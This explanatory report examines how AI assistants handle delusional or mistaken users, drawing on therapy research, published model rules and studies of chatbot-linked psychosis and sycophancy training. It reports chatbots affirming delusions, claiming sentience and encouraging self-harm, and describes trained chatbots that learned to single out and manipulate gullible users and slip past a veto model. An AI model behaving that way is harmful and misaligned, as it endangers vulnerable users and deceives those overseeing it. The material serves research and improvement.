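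Ruth may have a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) follows the American diagnostic manual in defining a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in light of conflicting evidence. That definition alone would also cover many political opinions. According to Bortolotti's encyclopedia entry *Delusion* (2009, revised 2026), the nature of delusions is controversial, but most definitions describe them as unusual beliefs that appear alongside mental distress.

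People can also fit new evidence into a delusion. One woman in Bortolotti's entry believed that a man was sending her proof of his love through licence plates and the colour purple. Both are so common that she could always find more confirmation. The arguments that weakened belief in conspiracy theories may not work as well on her, or on Ruth.

### Cognitive therapy for psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. Many psychiatrists used to avoid discussing a patient's delusions for fear of strengthening them. But in 1952 Beck described treating a man who thought the FBI was watching him. Part of the treatment was having the man look closely at how the supposed agents behaved.

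If Ruth saw a cognitive therapist today, the therapist would start by getting to know her. They might spend several sessions on her account of what has been happening, because she won't examine a frightening belief with someone she doesn't trust. The therapist would also look for what upsets her most, which may not be the mind-reading itself. She may be afraid that the newscasters will tell the country what she thinks of her mother, or she may have stopped sitting with her family in the evenings because the television is on.

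They would consider other explanations only after that. The therapist might ask when this began and how she was sleeping then, and mention that tired, anxious people often notice coincidences. Ruth could write down several explanations, including her own, and rate how likely each seems. She could also choose an unusual word before the news and count how often it comes up, as long as she and the therapist agree beforehand what each result would mean.

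Throughout, the therapist tries not to collude with Ruth's belief or confront her about it. If she asks whether the therapist believes her, the therapist can honestly say that they don't think newscasters can read minds, but that they can see how frightening this is and would like to understand it with her. Advising her to wear a hat during the news would be collusion, even if it calmed her, because the advice makes sense only if newscasters really can read her mind.

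Researchers disagree about how well cognitive therapy works for schizophrenia. In 2014, Sameer Jauhar and colleagues pooled trials of the therapy and found small effects. Patients who had it improved more than control groups, by 0.33 standard deviations on symptoms overall and by 0.25 on the group of symptoms that includes delusions and hallucinations. The effect on that group of symptoms was only 0.08 in trials where the assessors didn't know who had received the therapy, compared with 0.57 in the other trials, so assessors' hopes may account for much of the apparent benefit.

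Defenders of the therapy reply that general symptom scales are a poor measure of a treatment aimed at distress, and that the pooled trials mixed different kinds of therapy. Mark van der Gaag and colleagues looked only at trials in which therapists tailored the treatment to each patient, and found an effect of 0.36 on delusions, or 0.24 when the assessors were blinded. In 2021, Daniel Freeman's group in Oxford published a trial of a more focused programme, involving 130 people with persistent delusions of persecution. On a 100-point scale, conviction in the delusion fell about 11 points more among patients in the programme than among those who had friendly conversations with a therapist.

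Even the favourable results came from trained therapists who met each patient many times, usually while the patient was also taking medication. Clinical guidelines in England recommend at least 16 sessions. So a developer has no reason to expect an assistant to talk Ruth out of her belief in one evening, and an assistant that tried would probably press her too hard.

### The newscaster examples

Ruth's message comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models. Under the relevant rule, a model should affirm what a user feels without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. OpenAI illustrates the rule with two versions of the message and grades several replies to them.

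In the first version, the user says only that the newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant says the user seems to have noticed a strong link, and adds that minds sometimes find meaningful patterns in coincidences. It then asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking about, and suggests exploring both sides. In a reply that OpenAI rejects, the assistant calls the link uncanny and asks whether it happens more at certain times or on particular channels.

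A therapist might well ask that last question too. The question does harm here because it follows a sentence that agrees with the belief, so Ruth would probably take it as a request for more proof. An evaluator who looked only at the questions in a reply could miss the difference.

The approved reply also has weaknesses. A person can "notice" a link only if there is one, so the phrase fails the check suggested for Owen, which is whether a sentence would still be true if the belief were false. "It seems to you that they respond to your thoughts" would be safer. The reply also asks for counterevidence before asking how Ruth is. She may be distressed even though she hasn't mentioned it.

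In the second version, the user says that the newscasters are speaking directly to them and that it is becoming stressful, and asks for help listing the reasons they may be a target. OpenAI grades the same reply it approved in the first version as having minor issues here, because it doesn't respond to the signs of distress. The reply OpenAI approves for this version offers sympathy, asks no questions, and says that the assistant can't tell the user why newscasters would single them out. It explains that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives crisis contacts in case the user feels unsafe.

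OpenAI is probably right to want less probing once a user is distressed. Therapists seem to do the reverse, since they look for distress and work on it. But a therapist can see how a patient takes a question, slow down, and meet them again next week. An assistant that keeps probing might leave Ruth more frightened than before, alone at two in the morning with her belief half examined.

The two versions are hard to compare directly, though, because the second user also asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. Listing reasons would endorse the belief that they are being targeted, so an assistant should decline even if the user seems calm.

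### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues studied what happens when chatbots don't follow rules like these. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and the team used an AI model to label each one for 28 behaviours.

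More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. That figure depends partly on the definition, because the team counted reflective summaries as sycophantic, and Padesky recommends summaries if they are faithful. Other results are harder to excuse. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

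The chatbots also responded inconsistently when users voiced thoughts of harming themselves or others. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The team reports two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violence.

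Since the team chose people who had been harmed, these logs can't show how common such conversations are. They also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, because people may talk to chatbots more as they become ill. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model known for flattery.

*DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still behaved in ways characteristic of those spirals. But models differ a good deal. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers posed as a user who believed the world was a computer simulation, and kept some conversations going for more than 100 turns. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* (2026), Grok and Gemini performed worst, and Claude and the newest GPT model were the safest.

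### Cases in the clinic

Doctors have begun to publish cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks of intense use, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and eventually entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

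A single case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and mania can begin in a person's twenties for other reasons. A larger study suggests that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises the study, in which Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. It was a first episode for 61% of them. Chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and had rarely set off new ones.

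The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against that model than it sounds, since more people were using chatbots by then and more of the study period fell after the release than before it. The total of 28 is probably too low, because a chatbot appears in a patient's record only if somebody mentioned it.

Estimates from the companies are higher. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would presumably have been ill anyway, so the figure is a better measure of how often an assistant encounters these symptoms than of how often it causes them. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients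 in his clinic but had not seen one.

### Beliefs that a user and a chatbot build together

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that a delusion can develop between a user and a chatbot. People already use notebooks and phones to help them think, but a chatbot elaborates on a false belief and seems to confirm it, much as another person would, whereas a notebook only stores it. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed.

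An assistant that has spent a week helping Ruth interpret the news has supplied some of her reasons, even if chatbots have no beliefs and so Chail's delusion was his alone. She could explain her conclusion fluently in her own words, though many of the ideas would have come from the assistant. The assistant therefore has to correct its own earlier replies too.

Such corrections may not last. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users make delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5 and to models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Luthra then tried several interventions, such as telling the model to be honest or pointing out that its replies had made the user more confident. Each intervention led to explicit pushback, but the models drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user returned to them. The models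 correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge.

Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. The experiment was small and tested most of the interventions on a single model. Other models may resist better, at least on simpler falsehoods. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a study that repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement. The firmest model agreed with it in 0.08% of its replies and the least firm in 12.3%, though some models switched unpredictably between agreeing and disagreeing from one reply to the next. It is probably easier for a model to keep denying that a square has five sides than to keep disagreeing with a frightened person's long story.

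If Luthra is right, a developer could have a second copy of the model assess a worrying claim without the conversation that led up to it. The assistant should also openly take back its own mistakes. If it became more sceptical without explanation, Ruth might suspect that someone had tampered with it. It could tell her, "Earlier I said the newscasters were responding to you. I had no grounds for saying that."

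### What the text leaves out

An assistant can't tell from Ruth's message whether she has slept, what she has taken, or whether she is joking. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to help their labelling model distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Even then, two of them checked 133 messages that the model had labelled as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

Some of the missing facts are medical. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital, she had delusions, but she also had a fever, a fast pulse and fluctuating confusion, and hadn't slept for a week. Her doctors investigated extensively for a physical cause, and a chatbot that treated her messages purely as beliefs to discuss could have delayed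 that investigation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

A strange belief can be true. Some people really are being followed, and a student who claims a new method for predicting prices may have found something modest but real. An assistant can examine the method, or ask what the user has seen, without deciding whether the user is ill. It shouldn't tell the user that they are psychotic, because it doesn't know whether they are, and OpenAI also instructs its models not to provide diagnoses.

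### Consent when reasoning is impaired

Consent normally requires understanding what one is agreeing to, and a severe delusion may interfere with that. One could argue that the assistant therefore needn't wait for Ruth's consent, since her refusal to discuss the newscasters may itself be a symptom. Doctors sometimes treat patients against their will, as they did with Østergaard's patient, but they have to answer to the law when they do. They had also examined that patient in person, whereas an assistant can only go by the user's messages.

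Impairment makes it more acceptable for the assistant to raise a safety concern unasked, but not to try to change the belief. If Ruth's judgment is poor, her agreement to an hour of questioning also counts for less, and she will find it harder to notice a leading question or to stop. Tricking her would be worse. If the assistant secretly steered someone who already thinks that hidden people are influencing her mind, her suspicion would be true of the assistant, and finding out could put her off help altogether.

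Ruth's delusion about newscasters also doesn't make her incapable of making other decisions. If she wants help with a tax form, the assistant should help. OpenAI's example of mania is different because the delusion and the task are connected. A user who hasn't slept for two nights wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the assistant encourages rest, suggests talking to a professional or a loved one, and doesn't search for flights. That seems right, since the user can easily book the trip next week if it still appeals. But the assistant never says that it isn't searching for flights, and it would be more honest to say so and explain why.

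### When to stop asking

An assistant may ask Ruth about the evidence while she is calm, willing, and able to consider more than one explanation. It should stop if she becomes more upset or if her answers keep adding to the delusion. Suppose it asks whether the newscasters ever miss what she is thinking, and she replies that they do it on purpose to throw her off. Another question like that will probably give her another reason to be afraid. The assistant also has reason to stop testing the belief if she talks about acting on it or has gone several nights without sleep.

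The assistant may still need to ask some questions, and OpenAI's approved reply to the distressed user seems too cautious about asking them. The assistant could ask whether she feels in danger now, whether she has thought of hurting herself or anyone else, how she has been sleeping, and whether someone could be with her tonight. Her answers would help it judge whether she needs an appointment this week or an ambulance, and she could answer every question without having to defend what she believes.

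The assistant should then suggest help she might accept. If she doesn't think she is ill, she may refuse to see a psychiatrist about the newscasters but agree to see her doctor about not sleeping. That is a true reason for the visit, though not the only one, and she doesn't have to give up the belief first. The assistant could offer to help her write down what has been happening for the doctor. In that note, it should write that she believes the newscasters can read her thoughts, not that they can.

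## Developers' rules and how models are trained to follow them

OpenAI's rule about delusions is in the Model Spec, which the company has rewritten several times since 2024. Anthropic's constitution serves a similar purpose for Claude. Both companies want their models to be honest with users without pressuring them, but their rules fail to cover different situations. Training can also teach a model to behave differently from what the rules require.

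Suppose a café owner called Nadia tells an assistant that her price rise in March has driven her customers away. She pastes in her weekly takings and asks for a sign announcing that the old prices are back. The takings began to fall in January, when the council closed the road outside, and fell slightly faster after March. The higher prices may have driven some customers away, but they can't have started the decline.

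### "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

In its first Model Spec, OpenAI told models to inform people, not influence them, and to make them feel heard. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a user who thinks the Earth is flat. The model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user brought it up. When the user insists that it is flat, OpenAI's ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and the model isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI marks down a reply that calls the flat Earth a misconception.

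The rule can limit a model's goals, but it can't stop good information from changing minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found this when they told a model to inform people who believed conspiracy theories but not to persuade them.

Under this rule, Nadia's assistant could mention that the takings fell in January. If she answered that the prices were definitely to blame, the assistant would drop the subject. That respects her refusal and leaves the conclusion to her, but the two of them don't examine the question together, because the assistant never finds out why she is so sure. Six regulars might have told her they were leaving over the prices, which would be real evidence. OpenAI seems to have had doubts about the rule too, since it asked the public how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation and how anyone should determine what is factual.

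### "Seek the truth together"

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the rule with a group of rules under a new heading. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a balance in which the model avoids steering users to serve an agenda, but works to understand their goals and gives critical feedback when appropriate.

In one example, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI wants the model to argue for taxes, and rejects the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" Nine months earlier, it had recommended nearly the same reply to the user who believed the Earth was flat. The difference is that the user in the tax example asked to be challenged, and the rules now took that consent into account.

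OpenAI's definition of steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. The assistant that hid a vaccine's side effect from a parent would break the rule against steering. OpenAI also treats deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission if that information would materially change what the user understands to be true. Nadia's assistant should therefore tell her about January even if she doesn't ask.

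Some of OpenAI's wording is still too broad, such as its statement that the assistant should support users' explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". Taken literally, this would forbid the assistant from pointing out the January figures in the hope that Nadia reconsiders, even though other rules require it to do so. The ban on steering is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only steering that serves the assistant's own agenda. An assistant that invented a study to save Nadia from a bad decision might seem to be serving her interests, and only the separate rule against lying would clearly forbid it.

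OpenAI's heading describes a joint search, but most of the rules under it concern what the assistant tells the user. A model "may ask" why someone holds a view, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the questions should look for evidence on both sides. OpenAI deals better with users' ownership of their views, since it calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy. But a user could reach a conclusion freely and still be unable to explain it.

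The largest gap is that companies building products on OpenAI's models could override the defaults on objectivity and honesty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. A firm that sells discount campaigns to cafés could presumably have its assistant argue for Nadia's price cut in the same way. She couldn't consent to this influence, because she would think the assistant was giving its honest reading of her figures.

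### Later versions of the Model Spec

By October 2025, OpenAI had promised not to allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy in any deployment, including other companies' products. It also ruled out letting customisation override its main principles in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies to do the same but doesn't require it. Another company's one-sided sales assistant might therefore be acceptable unless it counted as manipulation.

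OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Nadia's request has such a premise, that the prices are to blame.

A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. One of the five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value is closer to ownership than anything in the earlier versions because it covers the user's understanding of the matter as well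 as their freedom to decide it.

The new text also covers users who might later regret what they ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out consequences the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This would suit Nadia well, because the assistant could show her the January figures before she prints the sign and would still write it.

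OpenAI leaves the model to judge when raising such points is "appropriate", so the rules on consent still lack detail. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back its instruction to be curious, which it seems to have regarded as a matter of style. This is a loss for joint inquiry, because an assistant with no curiosity about Nadia's reasons will tend to ask questions only to persuade her.

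Under OpenAI's new rules on memory, as described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and answer fully if asked how it used what it knows about them. If an assistant remembered that Nadia worries about money and chose its arguments accordingly, she could find that out by asking, but she would have to suspect it first.

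### Anthropic's list of legitimate means

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to try to change people's minds as long as it uses legitimate means. These include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude may therefore tell Nadia that cutting her prices could cost her money she can't spare, if that is true.

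Under the constitution, Claude should also protect users' epistemic autonomy, meaning their ability and right to form beliefs through their own reasoning. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on it. It should also volunteer information the user would want. Anthropic rules out white lies altogether, while OpenAI in 2025 accepted some as part of good conversation.

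The list of legitimate means includes only things Claude gives to the user, not questions it asks, so it offers little help in telling guided discovery from a string of leading questions. The disclosure test can identify some strings of leading questions. Anthropic also says little about whether users must consent to having their beliefs challenged. Good evidence remains a legitimate means however often Claude presents it, but a user who has twice asked to drop the subject could reasonably object if Claude brought it up again.

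Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but nobody can write one for every conversation. A model with good judgment could handle a case like Nadia's without a rule, but users can't easily predict what it will do. Both approaches depend on training to make the model behave as described, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

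### Why training rewards agreement

People can't score every reply during training, so developers have them compare a sample of paired replies. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and reward the assistant according to those predictions.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a model on human preferences can teach it sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time. They also found that when people compared two replies, they were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. People can make this mistake because they share the user's misconception and so think the correct reply is wrong.

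Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare two replies to people like Nadia, one that agrees and one that is candid, and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A common way of turning choices into rewards sets the gap between the two at the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In theory, a standard training method then changes the probability of each reply *y* like this:

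new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(r(*y*) / β)

Here r(*y*) is the reward, and β sets how strongly the developer penalises the model for departing from its old behaviour. If β is 0.1, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time. Real training stops short of this, and real replies differ in more than one way, but a developer who saw only the 55% figure might not expect so large a shift. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) cite a formal proof in *Ask Don't Tell* that training on human feedback amplifies sycophancy when replies that endorse the user's beliefs tend to receive higher learned rewards.

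### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added "an additional reward signal based on user feedback" from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

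OpenAI later said that this signal had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a trial seemed to like the update, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are probably worse than paid raters' judgments in this respect. Nadia is rating her own conversation, and unlike a paid rater, she has a stake in whether her prices were a mistake. She also rates it before she knows whether the sign brought anyone back, so her rating can't reflect whether the advice was good.

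### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win good ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. In a therapy-like setting, for example, a chatbot could get a better rating by encouraging a user to go back to a drug. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive.

Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

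The team then tried adding ordinary safety training, and having another model veto the worst replies before the chatbot could learn from them. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the veto didn't catch. The experiment shows that a model can learn manipulation nobody intended if it earns good ratings, but not how often this happens with real people, because the team designed some of the simulated users to be gullible.

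### Five things a developer could reward

Besides user approval, a developer could reward a model for how much it changes the user's belief, how accurate that belief ends up, how fairly the model acts, or whether the user still endorses the conversation a month later. Fairness is a process measure because it scores how the assistant tried to influence the user. Belief change and accuracy are outcome measures, which score what the user believed or did afterwards.

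Four replies to Nadia show how much the choice matters. In the first, the assistant agrees that the prices are to blame. In the second, it says that only she can judge. In the third, it cites a made-up study of 400 cafés as evidence that price rises don't lose customers. In the fourth, it points out that takings fell in January and fell a little faster after March, asks what she has heard from customers, and offers to write the sign whatever she decides.

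The scores below are illustrative guesses out of 10. "Belief change" means movement away from her original belief.

| Reply | Approval now | Belief change | Accuracy | Process | Endorsed after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaves it to her | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Invents a study | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Examines the takings with her | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Training would teach the model to agree with users if it rewarded their approval, and to invent studies if it rewarded changing their beliefs. Rewarding belief change would also teach it to talk Nadia out of the truth if she had been right about the prices. These risks of rewarding belief change are plausible because Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting the replies another model rated most persuasive made conversations less accurate.

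Rewarding accuracy seems safer, and it favours the last reply. But the invented study scores almost as well, because it leaves Nadia with a mostly true belief. If the real evidence were harder to explain, the lie could easily score higher. The developer also has to know the right answer, so this reward only works for questions that have one. Developers couldn't use it to score a conversation about whether Nadia should give up the café.

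Of the five scores, only the process score gives no credit to the answer with the invented study. Its weakness is that a model can learn the manner of a fair conversation without the substance. The model might end every reply with a warm, open question, or question someone at length who only wanted to know the maximum dose of a painkiller. Whoever scores the reply also needs to see Nadia's takings, because otherwise the answer with the invented study might look like the best supported of the four.

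Delayed endorsement gives flattery time to wear off. After a month at the old prices, Nadia may know whether they were the problem. But she would probably still be grateful for the invented study, since nothing has exposed it. The developer could first show her how the assistant produced its reply, in the spirit of Christman's test, and the lie's score might then fall from 7 to 1. That would be slow and expensive, and many users wouldn't answer. The choice-blindness experiments also showed that people can come to endorse views that someone has introduced without their noticing.

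Adding several scores together doesn't solve the problem. With belief change and accuracy combined, the invented study gets 16 points and the honest conversation 15. It would be better to make honesty a condition, so that any reply with a fabricated claim or a hidden omission scores zero. The developer could then use accuracy to choose among the remaining replies. But Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a model may learn to get around this kind of veto, so the developer would need people to keep reading the replies that pass.

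### Principles, dialogues and simulated users

In 2024, OpenAI planned to give the Model Spec to its researchers and the people who rate replies, and to explore how far models could learn directly from it. It has since trained some models to recall and reason about written policies before they answer. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training material. Claude helps write documents and conversations that illustrate the principles, and helps rank possible replies by how well they fit them.

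Written principles can cover many situations with little effort, but when a model ranks its own replies for training, its errors in judgement may carry over into the trained model. If it fails to identify a leading question, for example, it will rank that reply too highly. If a principle is illustrated only with easy cases, as Mowshowitz complains of the new Model Spec, the examples don't show how it applies to hard ones.

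Therapists could supply better examples by writing Socratic dialogues for the model to imitate. But because they would know the ending in advance, they might write clients who always change their minds, and the model could learn that conversations about beliefs end that way. A useful set would include people who turn out to be right, people who decline to discuss the matter, and people who stay unconvinced after a fair conversation. Some of the dialogues should be long, to guard against the drift back to agreement that Luthra found.

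A developer can also have the model practise on simulated users, which lets the developer control what differs between conversations. For example, the developer can give the model the same takings twice, once from a simulated Nadia who blames her prices and once from one who blames the road, and reward it for reading the figures the same way both times. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users caused the trouble because their approval was the reward. Simulated users are safer if they only take part in the conversation and something else scores the model.

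The grader is usually another model with a rubric, a written list of what to look for. The rubric must be written carefully, because a grader that used Moore and colleagues' definition of sycophancy would mark a model down for faithful summaries. Graders also differ in severity. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same replies for sycophancy, and Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave higher scores. Comparing two replies scored by the same grader is therefore more reliable than aiming for a particular score.

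### Turning statements into questions

Developers can reduce sycophancy somewhat without retraining a model. Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They rewrote each question as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction, and gave the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

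The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user phrased an idea as a question, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user asserted the same idea. Replies became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, and "I believe" had a stronger effect than "the user believes".

The team then had a model turn each assertion into a question before it was answered. Without this step, replies scored 1.13 on the team's statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy. Telling the model not to be sycophantic instead gave a score of 0.51. The score was 0.16 when the same model rewrote the assertion and then answered it, and −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting. Using a separate model probably helped because the answering model's input didn't show how sure the user was.

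The questions had no clear answers, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became more accurate. Two of the three models were also the graders. Still, the method would probably help Nadia, because asking "Has my price rise driven my customers away?" gives the assistant a reason to look at the figures.

Turning a user's statement into a question would also lose information the assistant needs. Nadia asked for a sign and didn't ask whether she was right, so the change would treat her as if she had consented to a fuller answer than she wanted. The loss would be worse with Ruth, because "Can newscasters read my thoughts?" leaves out how frightened she is. A developer could use the question to work out what the evidence supports, and the original message to decide how much of that to raise and how gently.

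Bhalla and Gligorić also found that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic helps only moderately and can backfire. They got better results by having the model consider how it would respond if the user had taken the opposite view, without changing the user's message.

### Training against sycophancy

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes. Models from Google agreed with obviously wrong sums when the user did, even though they could otherwise identify the sums as wrong. They did this less after training on made-up conversations in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. The training worked best when it left out claims the model couldn't judge for itself, probably because learning to ignore the user on those claims would make the model stubborn.

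Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, changed the training reward. They distinguish pressure independence (not changing an answer because a user insists or claims authority) from evidence responsiveness (changing it in response to evidence). Their method has the model write several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each score has five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the evidence in the prompt, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing too readily, and being factually correct.

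Sycophancy fell in all five trained models. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer, although the training had included no pressure of that kind. Separate scores are better than a single rating because the developer can see which part of the behaviour has changed. But improving one part can make another worse. If Nadia came back with a note from six regulars who had left over the prices, an assistant trained too hard on consistency might not revise its first interpretation of the takings.

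Training for other goals can undo this work. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt. The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply while keeping its content the same, whereas training for warmth seems to change the content too. A developer who wants a kind assistant could train it on replies that are warm but disagree with the user.

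Removing sycophancy directly can also damage a useful ability. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that supported sycophancy in open models. Deleting these weights greatly reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but the models became worse at taking in new information from a conversation, including corrections from reliable sources. Apparently, the same weights help a model accept both users' false claims and accurate information from sources such as textbooks.

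Ma and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained models to hold firm, so a developer who rewards only firmness will probably get a model that is hard to correct. The training examples should come in pairs. In one, Nadia repeats that the prices must be the cause, and the assistant is rewarded for keeping to what the takings show. In the other, she adds that the road reopened in February and the customers still didn't return, and the assistant is rewarded for taking the prices more seriously and telling her why.

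## How to test whether a model keeps to the line

After training an assistant, a developer needs to check whether it treats people like Nadia fairly. The developer could start by reading the conversations. Suppose the assistant asks Nadia what her customers have said, repeats her answers in her own words, and asks how they fit with her belief about the prices. A reader who doesn't have her weekly takings might give this conversation the top score and miss that the assistant never mentioned January.

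Measuring only the change in Nadia's belief would not show the developer whether the model kept to the line. Even the invented study of 400 cafés could have made her belief more accurate, and good evidence can change a belief a lot, as it did for many of the conspiracy believers Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied. An audit therefore needs to measure both the process and the outcome, and whoever scores the process has to see the evidence.

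*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for scoring the process separately: even a failed attempt at manipulation does some harm. If Nadia sees through the invented study, her belief stays the same, so an outcome measure records nothing.

### A therapist's rating scale as a rubric

Trainers of cognitive therapists have long scored recordings of therapy. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale covers a whole session in eleven items, one of them for guided discovery. Padesky's Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale is closer to what a developer needs, because raters apply it only to the parts of a session where the therapist tests a belief or helps the client learn from an experience. It has one item for each of her four stages, scored from 0 to 4, where 2 means competent with minor problems. Padesky expects a competent therapist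 to score at least 8 out of 16.

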